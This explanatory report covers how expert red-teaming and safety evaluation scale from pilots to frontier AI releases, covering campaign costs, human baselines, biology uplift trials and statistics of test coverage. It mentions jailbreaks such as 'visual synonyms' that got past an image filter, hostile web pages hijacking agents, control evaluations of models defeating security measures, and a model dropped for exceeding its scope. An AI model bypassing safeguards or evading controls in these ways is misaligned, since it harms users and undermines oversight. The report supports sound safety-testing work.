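# Scaling expert red-teaming and safety evaluation from pilot studies to frontier AI releases

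## What expert safety testing is, and what changes at a frontier release

In expert safety testing, specialists examine an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak protections, usually before its developer releases it. The specialists may be virologists, network security engineers, lawyers or people who know the politics of a particular region. Their work is mostly writing requests to the model, reading the answers and judging how much harm those answers could do. Developers use the results to decide what protections a model needs and whether to release it.

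The broadest term in the field is safety evaluation, which means any structured test of whether a model can cause, or is inclined to cause, serious harm. A fixed set of exam questions on virology counts as one. So does red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI system do something harmful or forbidden, in order to find and fix the weakness. AI developers borrowed the word from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates realistic attacks on a system, as Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* explains. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.)

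A pilot is a small expert-run test of one risk on one model, usually with a handful of people over days or weeks. A campaign is one round of red-teaming with a set scope, chosen testers and a deadline, and it may involve five people or more than a hundred. A frontier release is the launch of one of the most capable models of its time to the public or to many customers. A safeguard is a measure to prevent harmful answers, which can be a refusal the developer has trained into the model, a filter on its inputs or outputs, or a ban on an abusive account. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards.

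Coverage is the share of a system's possible failures in use that testing had a real chance of finding. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody has the full list of failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described the space of possible harms from a general-purpose language model as "unknown and unbounded". But it is often easy to see where coverage is zero. For example, a test that runs only in English cannot find a failure that appears only in Farsi.

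Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in English and Farsi. According to the Financial Times (2023), she looked for gendered answers, racial preferences and religious bias, specifically about head coverings, and found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities even in later versions of the model. This kind of testing needs no dangerous material. A tester might ask for a description of a job applicant who wears a headscarf, first in English and then in Farsi, and compare the adjectives. If the Farsi answer is worse, she rewords the request a few times to see whether the difference persists. She then saves the prompts and answers with a severity rating and her reasons for it. The developer can adjust the model and test the next version with the same prompts.

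### Can the model do harm, and do its safeguards hold?

Testers assess a model's capability and its safeguards separately. They test whether the model, at its best, could give someone real help in causing serious harm, and whether anyone can still get that help once the safeguards are in place.

Capability tests and safeguard tests require different conditions. In Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, capability tests typically come after the developer has trained the model to follow instructions and before it adds safeguards. Testers may use any method to get the model's best performance that the attacker they have in mind could plausibly use, including further training and extra software around the model. Safeguard tests come after the safeguards are in place, and testers rely mainly on how they word their requests.

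Anthropic's biosecurity work in 2023 tested a model's capabilities. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, who assessed how far its model could help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic taught the experts how to jailbreak the model and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring used on its public products, because they could not have learned what the model knew from its refusals. Testing of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators, which were already known to be capable of drawing sexually explicit pictures, found a weakness in the safeguards against them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers got past the filter with "visual synonyms", words for things that look like the forbidden thing. OpenAI reinforced the filter before deployment.

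For several years, the main argument for releasing a model was that it was too weak to do serious harm. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, said developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores, reasoning that a model that fails a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. If a model lacks the knowledge, no jailbreak in any language can extract it, so one well-run capability test covers every user.

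Once a model passes a capability test, its developer can no longer cite a lack of skill as evidence that it is safe. Lab-Bench, a test of biology skills, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview model scored 75% on the Lab-Bench task of fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts reach with internet access. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since a written test differs from laboratory work, but the developer then has to show that the safeguards hold, which is a much larger job. Testers can stop a capability test once the model has given convincingly dangerous help, but to test safeguards they have to search for any phrasing, language or combination of tools that gets through, and if they find none, they may have stopped too early.

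Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another organisation that develops such tests, predicted in the same article that arguments from inability would fail within about a year. He was right at least in biology, where several developers launched models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their own tests could no longer rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons. Developers still need capability testing at that point, because they have to know what a model can do before they can decide what to guard against, but experts spend more of their time attacking protections. Some of those protections guard against the model itself. In Redwood's control evaluations, human red-teamers propose ways a model could defeat the security measures around it, and the test then checks whether the model can carry them out.

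### From crowdworkers to outside experts

Early red-teaming of language models relied on the general public. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get an AI assistant to say offensive or harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (unsuccessful) to 4 (very successful). The project collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Larger models were harder to attack among those Anthropic had trained on human preferences to be helpful and harmless, but the other kinds of model showed no clear trend with size.

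The dataset also showed the limits of relying on crowd workers. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some of them, paid by the task, filled in a template over and over ("tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y"). No worker asked for malicious code, although the models were trained partly on Python programs. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff found that the preference-trained model would misbehave when asked to play a malevolent character, a type of attack absent from the released data. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether the workers could tell a working recipe for a bomb or methamphetamine from nonsense, and suggested that organisations with the relevant expertise could do that part of the testing.

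In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to red-team DALL-E 2 before release, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. That August, it began recruiting experts to test GPT-4, in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports more than 50 experts, while the Frontier Model Forum's account of the same exercise gives 41. They worked on early versions of the model and on later ones with safeguards under development, so the same campaign tested both capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, that the card did not cover image input or custom fine-tuning, and that the exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

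Within a year, this kind of testing had become an expectation. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists model evaluation and red-teaming among the practices that many leading companies committed to in July 2023. OpenAI later published accounts of its red-teaming for GPT-4o, o1 and other models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming as a recognised, central part of AI risk assessment, but adds that red teams sometimes miss existing vulnerabilities.

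### How the load grows

The most visible difference between a pilot and a release is the number of people affected. When OpenAI widened its DALL-E 2 preview in May 2022, it planned to add up to 1,000 users a week (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The number of testers has grown far more slowly. GPT-4o had just over 100 external testers in 2024. Testing does not have to keep pace with the user count, because when a developer fixes a flaw that one tester found, it is fixed for everybody. But a billion users bring purposes and circumstances that no tester thought to try. Some problems, such as a system's reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

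Testing for a frontier release also covers more risks than a pilot, which covers one. OpenAI explored 12 areas for GPT-4, from privacy and cybersecurity to weapons and economic effects, and its later list of possible areas for a campaign includes medicine, law, elections and the use of tools. A chemist cannot stand in for an election specialist, so each new area tends to need its own recruits, as well as its own account of who might do what harm to whom.

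Findings from expert testing also depend on which version of the model is tested. When Microsoft built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, more than 20 of its specialists first probed the raw model to learn what could go wrong. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat with its protections in place, in weekly rounds, and still found risks that weren't on the list they had started from. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests whenever the training data or the protections change, the developer trains the model further, or the model gains a tool or becomes part of a larger system. During an active release period, that can mean every few weeks. A finding about one version is weak evidence about the next, because the flaw may be gone or a fix elsewhere may have introduced a new one.

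Testing in more languages multiplies the work again. The external testers in OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, whereas the group that tested GPT-4 was largely Western. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's user base is also becoming more global and diverse, and that people use the product for a broader range of tasks the longer they have it.

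These factors are hard to handle together because the number of combinations multiplies. Twelve risk areas on two versions of a model make 24 pairings, and testing each pairing in 45 languages makes 1,080 combinations, not counting tool use. Many of these aren't worth an expert's time, but somebody has to decide which ones to skip, and each wrong decision lowers coverage.

Giving a model tools changes what counts as a failure. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence and a member of the GPT-4 red team, told the Financial Times in 2023 that the system was "frozen" and wondered what would happen if it gained access to the internet. OpenAI's personal agents, which it calls dots, now browse websites on their own computer and act without waiting for a prompt. They can sign in to the user's accounts with permission and pay for purchases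 once the user confirms each payment. Testers of such an agent have to check what it does in other people's systems as well as the text it produces, and whether a hostile web page could take control of it.

Agents also work for longer. The crowdworkers of 2022 could finish a conversation in four turns, but an agent's task may run through hundreds of steps. Each trial therefore takes longer to run and to read, and a mistake at an early step may cause harm only much later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are still limited and lack common standards. The *Singapore Consensus* singles out systems in which several agents interact as particularly difficult to red-team.

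Judging an individual answer, which was already difficult, has also become harder. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it only to 0.49. Those reviewers were judging whether an assistant had said "something bad". A reviewer of a laboratory protocol has to know whether a missing step would ruin the experiment, and few people do. Ahmad and colleagues expect judges to need more knowledge as models become more capable. They also expect successful jailbreaks to take more effort as models become more robust, which would mean more expert hours for each finding.

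Release schedules leave only short windows for all of this. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol, a model one tier below it, later the same month, as the Macedonian outlet Denar reported in *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно*. It dropped a third model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it too often went beyond its intended scope. By comparison, external testing of GPT-4o alone ran from early March to late June 2024. A company can test several models in parallel, but a virologist working on one is unavailable for the others.

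Hiring in proportion to the load would therefore be very expensive, and perhaps impossible for the scarcest specialists. But some of the work can be reused across models. Microsoft used examples from its Bing Chat sessions as seeds for larger test sets. A prompt that exposed a stereotype in Farsi costs almost nothing to run again, though a person still has to judge new kinds of answers. How far expert testing can scale depends on which parts of the work grow with the load and which a developer can do once and reuse.

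## How an expert campaign works, and where the hours go

Before testing begins, the developer has to decide which harms to look for, who would recognise them and which version of the model those people should see. Testers then probe the model and write up what they find, and the developer's staff decide what counts as a violation, fix it and test again. Ahmad and colleagues, describing OpenAI's practice, say this takes a lot of staff time and money, and warn that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale. They include no figures, but Anthropic published a count of expert hours for its 2023 biology pilot, which gives a rough idea of where the time goes.

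### Deciding what to look for

A campaign first produces a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, to whom and by what means. At OpenAI, staff usually write the first version because they have seen early test results and know which new abilities to expect. They also consider past problems with the company's content policies and how people are likely to use the product. Outside experts then narrow or widen the plan. In cybersecurity, for example, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking whether the model makes an attack faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise, and whether it helps with tasks such as finding bugs or writing fraudulent messages tailored to one victim.

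Biology needed more outside help at this stage. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) describes working with experts who had decades of experience to establish which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would need to be. One alarming paragraph was not enough to show that a model was dangerous, since an attacker would usually need many correct pieces of information in sequence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the experts also helped identify the barriers that stop people from causing such harm today, and devised diagnostic tasks to test whether a model could get someone past them.

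Most of this work carries over to the next model, but very little carries over to another risk area. The practical difficulties of making a pathogen don't change when a developer releases a new chatbot, so the experts only have to revise the threat model when the new system can do something that changes an attacker's options, such as operating laboratory software.

### Choosing the testers and the version they see

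The threat model largely determines who should do the testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more interested in people with experience of misinformation and biased imagery. The Frontier Model Forum recounts that Microsoft found most of its GPT-4 testers among its own lawyers, engineers and policy staff, but for national security it gave a small group of specialists access to the model and then interviewed them.

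Recruiting testers creates obligations that also take staff time. Testers have to think like attackers and read disturbing material, sometimes about groups they belong to, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. Many testers also have research or business interests in AI, so early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage over competitors. A developer can reuse its contracts and list of vetted people in later campaigns in the same field.

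Staff then choose which version of the model to provide. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, which differ mainly in how many safeguards are present:

- **An early version without safeguards** can reveal emerging abilities in time to influence the rest of the model's training. But it may be hard to use and show less than the finished model can do, and engineers often have to prepare it specially.
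- **A version with some safeguards**, such as trained refusals, lets testers attack those refusals and try abilities the model gained in later training. Its behaviour will still differ from that of the released product.
- **A version with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system** comes closer to the product, although it may lack the monitoring and account bans that would stop a persistent attacker.
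- **The released product** has everything in place, including any connected tools, but by then users have access to whatever the testers find.

Tests on an early version of a model may understate the danger because that version is less capable, while refusals may mask a dangerous ability in a later version. A developer that wants to know about both abilities and safeguards therefore has to pay for at least two rounds of testing on each model, and has to choose again each time which versions to test.

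The interface also affects how testers work. OpenAI has given testers API access, which suits people who want to send prompts in bulk, and the ordinary product, which shows them what a user would see. It has also used specialised platforms that display several answers side by side with set questions about them. Each interface requires different skills, and a platform built for collecting ratings leads testers to do set tasks rather than explore freely. Engineers can reuse an interface for later models, though they may have to extend it when a model starts to handle speech or operate other software.

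### Probing the model and writing up the results

Before testing begins, staff write instructions that describe the model, its existing safeguards, the priority risks and how to record results. The wording can affect what testers look for. To discover unfamiliar risks, OpenAI often lets testers explore as they like. For a known risk, it may specify the threat model and the form of the findings.

Probing takes up most of the experts' time. Anthropic estimates that subject specialists and people who know language models together need 100 hours or more to understand what a model can do in one domain. Its biology pilot took more than 150 expert hours, an average of only about six a week. Anthropic did not say how many experts took part or how they divided their time, and that total probably leaves out much of its own staff's work on the interface and follow-up tests. If each of the 12 risk areas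 that OpenAI explored for GPT-4 needed 100 hours, probing one version of a model would take 1,200 hours.

In the pilot, the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas studied. Larger models seemed more capable, and Anthropic expected tool access to increase the risk further. The company concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up someone's misuse of biology compared with internet access alone, and enable some tasks the person could not otherwise do. Both effects were probably small in 2023, but the company thought they might become a real danger within two or three years.

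Outsiders can't check these conclusions, because Anthropic kept the details secret for security reasons. The comparison with the internet also relied largely on expert judgement. Anthropic said that directly measuring the speed-up over a search engine was a very important experiment to run repeatedly on future models, and it finished the pilot with more experiments to run than it had at the start.

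For some harms, a developer can sharply reduce the human effort. In another of the Frontier Model Forum's case studies, Google DeepMind used one language model to generate about 500,000 questions that might draw offensive replies from its Gopher model, and an automated scorer to judge the replies. But an automated scorer can detect an insult far more easily than it can assess whether a laboratory protocol would work, which is the judgement the biology pilot hired experts to make.

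Each finding then needs a written record. OpenAI's usual format contains:

- the prompt and the model's answer, or the whole conversation;
- the category of risk;
- a severity rating, such as low, medium or high;
- the tester's reasons for that rating and any context a reader would need.

The last item takes the most thought, and it lets an engineer without a biology degree understand why an ordinary-looking answer is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues expect the format to become more complicated as testers use long conversations, speech and tools. If an agent sends a harmful email on its fortieth step, a record of only the first prompt and the last answer will not explain much. The developer can reuse the template for years, but testers have to write new entries for each model. The developer also has to restrict who can read the entries, because a detailed account of an unknown jailbreak would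 help an attacker.

### From a finding to a fix

When the reports come in, the developer's policy staff work out which ones describe something its rules forbid. The answer is often unclear. Ahmad and colleagues call this a key challenge at the end of a campaign, and note that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. If no rule covers a finding, staff must decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave.

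For example, testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. That could help with fraud or impersonation, but it was also a malfunction, since the model was meant to use a preset voice. OpenAI made the preset voice the standard and built safeguards and tests to detect departures from it. It could then apply the same standard to later models that speak. Policy work therefore takes less time in familiar areas, though a model with a new ability is likely to raise questions the existing rules don't cover.

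Engineers do most of the work of fixing the problem. After the biology pilot, Anthropic changed its training process to help the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, which meaningfully reduced harmful outputs. It also found that filters made it harder for an attacker to get the chain of expert-level information they would need. It used both measures in its public model. A filter outside the model may work on the next one with some adjustment, but training changes have to be built into each new model.

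Each fix also needs testing, and this labour accumulates. After each weekly round on Bing Chat, Microsoft's specialists gave their results to the teams responsible for measurement and safeguards, and new findings changed the priorities for further investigation. Microsoft did not regard these rounds as a replacement for measurement at scale, which needs far more examples than people can write by hand. Developers can save some of this labour by turning old findings into automated tests, but they still need people to look for ways around each new safeguard.

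Anthropic planned to expand this process after 2023 by turning expert knowledge into automated tests, hiring a research team and applying the same method to other subjects. It also called for independent organisations that could carry out national security evaluations, and began work on a procedure for developers to report dangerous findings to one another and to governments. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic hoped to standardise a process that was still "more art than science". Standard methods would reduce the planning for each campaign and make models easier to compare, but people would still have to spend hours testing each model.

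### Human baselines

Red-teamers can show that a model gave a dangerous answer, but to compare its abilities with a person's, evaluators also need a human baseline, which measures how well or how fast people do the same task. Good baselines require skilled people, often for longer than the red-teaming does.

METR uses baselines to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. They fitted the results to a curve:

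p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. The method depends heavily on t, so if the evaluators' figures for human time were all half the true values, the model's calculated time horizon would also be half its true value.

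To measure t, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines that took 2,529 hours in total. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who averaged about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for finishing a task and for beating other people's times.

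Only 286 of 558 attempts on the two collections of longer tasks succeeded, and the success rate on the longest tasks was often below 50%. METR calculates the length of a task from successful attempts, so it may pay for many hours that never yield a usable time. Some failures had little to do with difficulty, because the payment scheme gave contractors a reason to abandon a hard task for one where they expected to earn more. Leaving out the failures also makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finish tend to be faster.

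The choice of people matters as much as their number. On a few real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Both times are human baselines for the same task, but a model that matches the contractor may still be far slower than the maintainer.

These costs help to explain why METR has measured human times for so few of its longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but used estimated times for all but 5 of them. The earlier set had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16%. Estimates are far cheaper, and an experienced engineer can often make a reasonable guess, but an error in the guess directly affects the model's score.

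If an evaluator wants 30 tasks that each take an expert 16 hours, and asks three people to do each one, the work takes 30 × 16 × 3 = 1,440 expert hours, or 36 full working weeks for one person. If models improve and the tasks have to be twice as long, the total rises to 2,880 hours, more than all the baselines in the 2025 study combined. These totals assume that every attempt succeeds. If half of the attempts fail after running for the full time, the evaluator needs twice as many hours, although in practice many people give up early.

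Evaluators can reuse a task's baseline for every model they test until the task becomes too easy, which may happen soon. METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and said its enlarged set already had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. At that rate, an evaluator who kept the same number of tasks and people but lengthened the tasks to match would need almost seven times as many hours after one year, or roughly 10,000 hours instead of the 1,440 in the example.

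### Uplift trials

Even an accurate comparison between a model and an expert doesn't show how much the model would help a non-expert. An uplift trial measures this by comparing a group of people who have access to the model with a group who work without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide the performance of people with the model by the performance of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model made no difference and 2 means it doubled performance. They also recommend testing the model alone, to find out whether people contributed anything beyond passing on its answers.

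Most public trials have been small. Of the nine studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list, one by Anthropic had 8 people in each group and one by OpenAI had 25, while several gave no sample size. In most trials, participants also produced written plans or answers, which are quicker and safer to assess than laboratory work. Anthropic reported that novices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better on weapons-related tasks than those without a model, but even the best plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

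*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which began in June 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and then-current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, then worked up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

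The participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

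Access to the models did not clearly help people complete the whole sequence. Four of the 77 people with a model finished all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that a model raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with a model also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even if they didn't finish.

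Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need around 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

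The participants' behaviour also makes the result harder to interpret. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Two-fifths of those with a model never showed it a picture of their work, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a novice had little chance of noticing. A more skilled user might have got much more out of the same systems, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

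On desk work, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found substantial uplift. It compared novices with and without models on eight sets of problems they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The two results are compatible, since a model can help someone answer a question about an experiment without helping them carry it out. A developer therefore can't simply replace the laboratory trial with a cheaper desk study.

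The laboratory trial took far more time than any red-teaming campaign described here. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average and spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory in total. Four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year. METR (2026), an account by one of its researchers who helped run the trial, puts the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The researcher argues that the need for skilled staff is a greater obstacle than money, because the trial cost about as much as a major biology benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). The researcher's estimates are $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test.

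The models were old by the time the trial's results came out. The first participants had access to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Four new frontier models were released during the trial, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session and nearly eight months after the first. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Anthropic's own studies of virus reconstruction found an uplift ratio of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The rise is modest, but Anthropic did not publish the design or the number of participants, so it is hard to say how outdated the laboratory result was.

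METR proposes running trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks for the releases in between. It says most of the cost is fixed and adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. This is true if the aim is to measure the effect of current models as a whole. Participants in the 2025 trial could switch freely between models, so the result does not show how much any one model helped. Measuring that would require a separate group of participants for each model. The proposal also depends on developers being able to strengthen safeguards after release, which they cannot do once they have published a model's weights for anyone to download and run.

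Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and reserving human trials for occasional checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set threshold. That would cost much less per model. But nine studies with different tasks and measures provide little data for building such a formula. The laboratory trial is another reason for caution, because the models already did very well on biology benchmarks, and experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of people with a model to finish the core tasks, about five times the share that did. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, commits in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, to repeating the trial as models change, which would provide further checks on what benchmarks predict.

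### Which costs repeat

The table below separates work that a developer or evaluator can do once from work it has to repeat. The ratings are rough judgements based on the campaigns and studies above. A "new risk area" is one where the organisation has no previous work to draw on.

| Step | Fixed cost | Cost per model | Cost per risk area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Low: a standard method | Low, unless the model has new abilities | High: specialists start afresh |
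| Choice of testers | Medium: contracts, vetting and support | Low to medium: rehiring and filling gaps | High: new specialists |
| Version and interface | High: a secure testing platform | Medium: preparing several versions | Low, unless the area needs special tools |
| Probing | Low: general training | High: new expert hours on each version | High: 100 hours or more, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Written findings | Low: a template and rating scale | High: new records and severity judgements | Medium: specialist rating criteria |
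| Policy decisions | Medium: a basic set of rules | Low to medium: unfamiliar cases | High at first, then lower |
| Fixes | Medium: filters and training methods | High: training changes and adjustment | Medium to high: new examples and filters |
| Retesting | Medium: tools for rerunning old prompts | High: reruns and fresh attacks after each fix | Medium: specialists to judge the results |
| Human baselines | Medium: recording and scoring systems | Low until models outgrow the tasks | High: 1,440 hours in the example above |
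| Uplift trial | High: staff, laboratory and procedures | Low to join a shared trial, high for a separate result | High: new tasks, safety checks and participants |

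## What a small test can say about a large release

Suppose testers pick 3,000 requests at random from the kind a model will receive in use, and none produces a harmful answer. The true failure rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that the sample happened to contain no failures. If each request has a chance p of failing, the chance of n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three: after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

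For 3,000 trials, that upper bound is 0.1%. If the model then receives 100 million comparable requests, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 failures. The real number may be far smaller, but the test can't rule out 100,000. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million requests, testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't, because people write them in families from a shared template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adjusts for this with a standard formula from survey research:

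effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

m is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the 3,000 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide as much information as about 880 independent prompts, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but positive correlation within families certainly raises the bound.

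It also matters what the testers count. In one of Kaur's examples, Anthropic sampled five answers from Claude 2 for each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a harmful answer. That gives a failure rate of about 1.2% per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but readers can't calculate the rate per answer because Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

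### Why an expert's success rate is not a failure rate in use

The rule of three applies to real use only if the testers' requests resemble the users' requests. Expert red-teamers deliberately choose unusual requests, follow up on anything promising and drop whatever doesn't work. If a specialist gets dangerous help in 30 of 100 attempts, it doesn't follow that 30% of users would, or even 30% of malicious users, since most of them will never try her methods. Her figure also depends on when she stops, because once she has a jailbreak that works, she could keep repeating it and push her success rate towards 100%.

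A test that finds no failures is no easier to generalize from. Kaur points out that testers can keep finding none while the failure rate in use is close to 100%, if all the failures come from requests that users make constantly and testers almost never make. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for harms that developers left off their list. Gaikwad also found that non-English prompts elicited harms that English benchmarks had missed in a current model. Automated attackers working from the same list have the same gap, however many prompts they send.

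Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because attacks should differ from everyday conversation. A comparison with real attackers' requests would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

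Expert campaigns also contain far fewer trials than they appear to. A tester who sends 100 messages, each written in response to the last reply, has run only one trial by Kaur's count, because the messages aren't independent. A second trial needs another team that starts from scratch. If five such teams all failed to break a model, the exact version of the rule (3/n is too crude for such small numbers) would give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the chance that a sixth team would succeed. This bound applies to skilled attackers, so it may matter more for a dangerous capability than a much tighter bound on ordinary requests, but it is far too loose to show that the safeguards hold.

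### Estimating what the testers have not found

A campaign can't give a failure rate, but how often its findings repeat is evidence about what the testers missed. Suppose staff sort a campaign's 240 findings into 120 distinct kinds, of which 60 turned up once, 20 turned up twice and the rest more often. The 60 kinds that turned up only once suggest that there are more to find. If nearly every kind had turned up several times, the team would probably be running out of new ones.

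The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this precise. The chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is roughly the share of findings whose kind has appeared only once:

60 / 240 = 25%

A related formula from ecology, Chao1, estimates how many kinds exist in total, including those nobody has seen. It uses the number of kinds seen so far, the number seen once and the number seen twice:

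120 + 60² / (2 × 20) = 210

Ecologists use Chao's method to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies this family of methods to machine learning, describes Chao's figure as a lower bound, so the campaign has probably missed at least 90 kinds.

The 25% is uncertain. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error of a Good-Turing estimate is at most about 0.61/n, so with 240 findings the typical error is up to 5 percentage points. An inequality quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is within 33 points, so the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 58%.

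Staff can also change both figures by sorting the same findings differently. If they decided that the 60 one-off kinds were 30 kinds seen twice each, the Good-Turing estimate would drop from 25% to zero and Chao1 from 210 to 90. A developer therefore needs to define a "kind" before it looks at the results. One practical definition is that two findings are of the same kind if the same fix would stop both.

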